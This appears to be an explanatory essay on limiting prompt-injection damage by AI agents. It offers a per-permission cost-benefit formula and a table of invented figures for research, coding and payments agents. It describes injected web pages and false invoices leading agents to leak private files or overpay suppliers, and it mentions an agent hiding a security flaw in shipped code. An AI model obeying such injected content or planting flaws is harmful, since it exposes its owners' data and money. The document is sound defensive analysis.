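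People are also tempted to give a safer model more access, as Anthropic did when it let Claude work with internal services that Claude could take down. Suppose a company will accept an expected loss of T and grants as much access as that allows. The possible damage is then D = T / P(S), so halving P(S) doubles D. The agent becomes more useful, but the expected loss stays the same. That may be a reasonable trade, and Anthropic argues that more is lost by not deploying agents as they become able to do the work of a whole team.

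The trade is dangerous if the company has underestimated P(S). If it accepts an expected loss of $20 a month and estimates P(S) at 0.1% from a static test, it will expose $20,000. If an adaptive attacker actually succeeds 10% of the time, the expected loss is $2,000 a month, 100 times what the company meant to accept.

Tight limits let people supervise less. Anthropic provides a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended. Running it unattended gives up little protection if users were approving nearly everything anyway, but nobody is watching for harm that the container allows. Users can still supervise without approving each action. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often.

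For some agents, developers can't set tight limits in advance. An agent that runs any errand on the web, for example, has to read strangers' pages and act on many sites. Anthropic thinks the model has to make up for limits that the environment lacks. Users can also set some limits for each task. OpenAI advises people using Atlas to stay logged out of sites that the task doesn't require, and to avoid broad requests such as telling the agent to take whatever action their email needs.

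### A rule for each permission

A developer can decide how to divide the work by considering one permission at a time. Let s be the most an attacker could cost the owner by abusing the permission, and r the share of that loss the owner could recover. Let n be the number of attempts expected in a month and p the chance that each one succeeds. Finally, let u be the permission's monthly value compared with a safer substitute, such as having the agent ask first. If attempts are independent and the first success causes the whole loss, the permission is worth granting when

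u > [1 − (1 − p)^n] × (1 − r) × s

The estimate of p should come from adaptive tests. Without such tests, it's safest to assume the attacker will succeed and set the part in square brackets to 1. Some permissions are dangerous only in combination, as in Meta's Rule of Two, so the developer should evaluate those as a group. Because the formula compares averages, an owner who couldn't survive the loss should refuse the permission even when the formula supports granting it.

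The easiest step is to remove permissions that the agent hardly uses, which makes sense whatever p is. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a research agent, which doesn't need to modify financial accounts. The developer can then restrict permissions that could lead to large, irreversible losses. Training and detectors are most useful for protecting whatever access remains.

### Three agents

The table applies the formula to three agents, using invented figures. The payments agent faces more attempts because anyone can email it an invoice.

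| Permission | Attempts a month | Loss after recovery | Monthly value | Expected loss, p = 1% | Expected loss, p = 0.1% | Expected loss, p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent: open any web address while holding private files | 20 | $200,000 | $500 | $36,400 | $3,960 | $400 |
| Coding agent: edit project files | 20 | $500 | $5,000 | $91 | $10 | $1 |
| Coding agent: hold the keys to a live product | 20 | $500,000 | $2,000 | $91,000 | $9,900 | $1,000 |
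| Payments agent: pay anyone, up to $20,000 | 100 | $20,000 | $100 | $12,700 | $1,900 | $199 |
| Payments agent: pay known suppliers, up to $2,000 | 100 | $500 | $300 | $317 | $48 | $5 |

**The research agent** can't change anything, but it can leak private files through the web addresses it opens, and nobody can take back a leaked file. With p at 0.1%, the expected loss is about eight times the permission's value, so the developer should separate the private files from the open web.

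How the developer limits damage determines how much utility is lost. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* presents an optional setting for people at higher risk. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* explains that the setting reliably switches off tools that an attacker could use to steal data. Willison (2026) approved of the design because no AI model enforces it, but he inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined data thief. According to Gend's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits browsing to stored copies of pages and disables Deep Research, ChatGPT's research agent. For people at higher risk, a better option may be to let one agent search the live web without access to private files and another read those files without web access.

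An injection can still make the first agent's report misleading. Restricting permissions doesn't prevent that, so the user has to rely on the model's resistance and check important claims against their sources.

**The coding agent** should be free to edit project files, because programmers keep earlier versions and can reverse a bad change. The keys to the live product should stay outside its sandbox unless p is very low. The $500 figure for losses from file edits depends on someone reviewing the code before release. If the agent hides a security flaw in code that customers then install, restoring the old version won't undo any thefts that have already happened. Since writing code is the agent's job, a sandbox can't prevent such a flaw. The developer should therefore put the effort saved on routine approvals into reviewing code before release.

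**The payments agent** gains little from being able to pay anyone, and stolen money is hard to recover, so the cap and the list of suppliers come first. Google's design for a refund agent follows the same principle. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* reports that the model does the reasoning while the surrounding infrastructure enforces strict limits. Díaz and colleagues also recommend that a person confirm significant payments.

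Improving the model is still worthwhile here, even with the cap and the supplier list. If p is 1%, false invoices that make the agent overpay suppliers cost an average of $317 a month, slightly more than the $300 the permission is worth. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers the cost to $48 and makes unattended payments worthwhile.

If p were 0.01%, the formula would also allow the research agent to open any address while holding private files, and the coding agent to hold the keys to the live product. The company would then be risking $200,000 on the first agent and $500,000 on the second, based on its estimate of p. By the rule of three, supporting that estimate would take about 30,000 independent attacks without a success.
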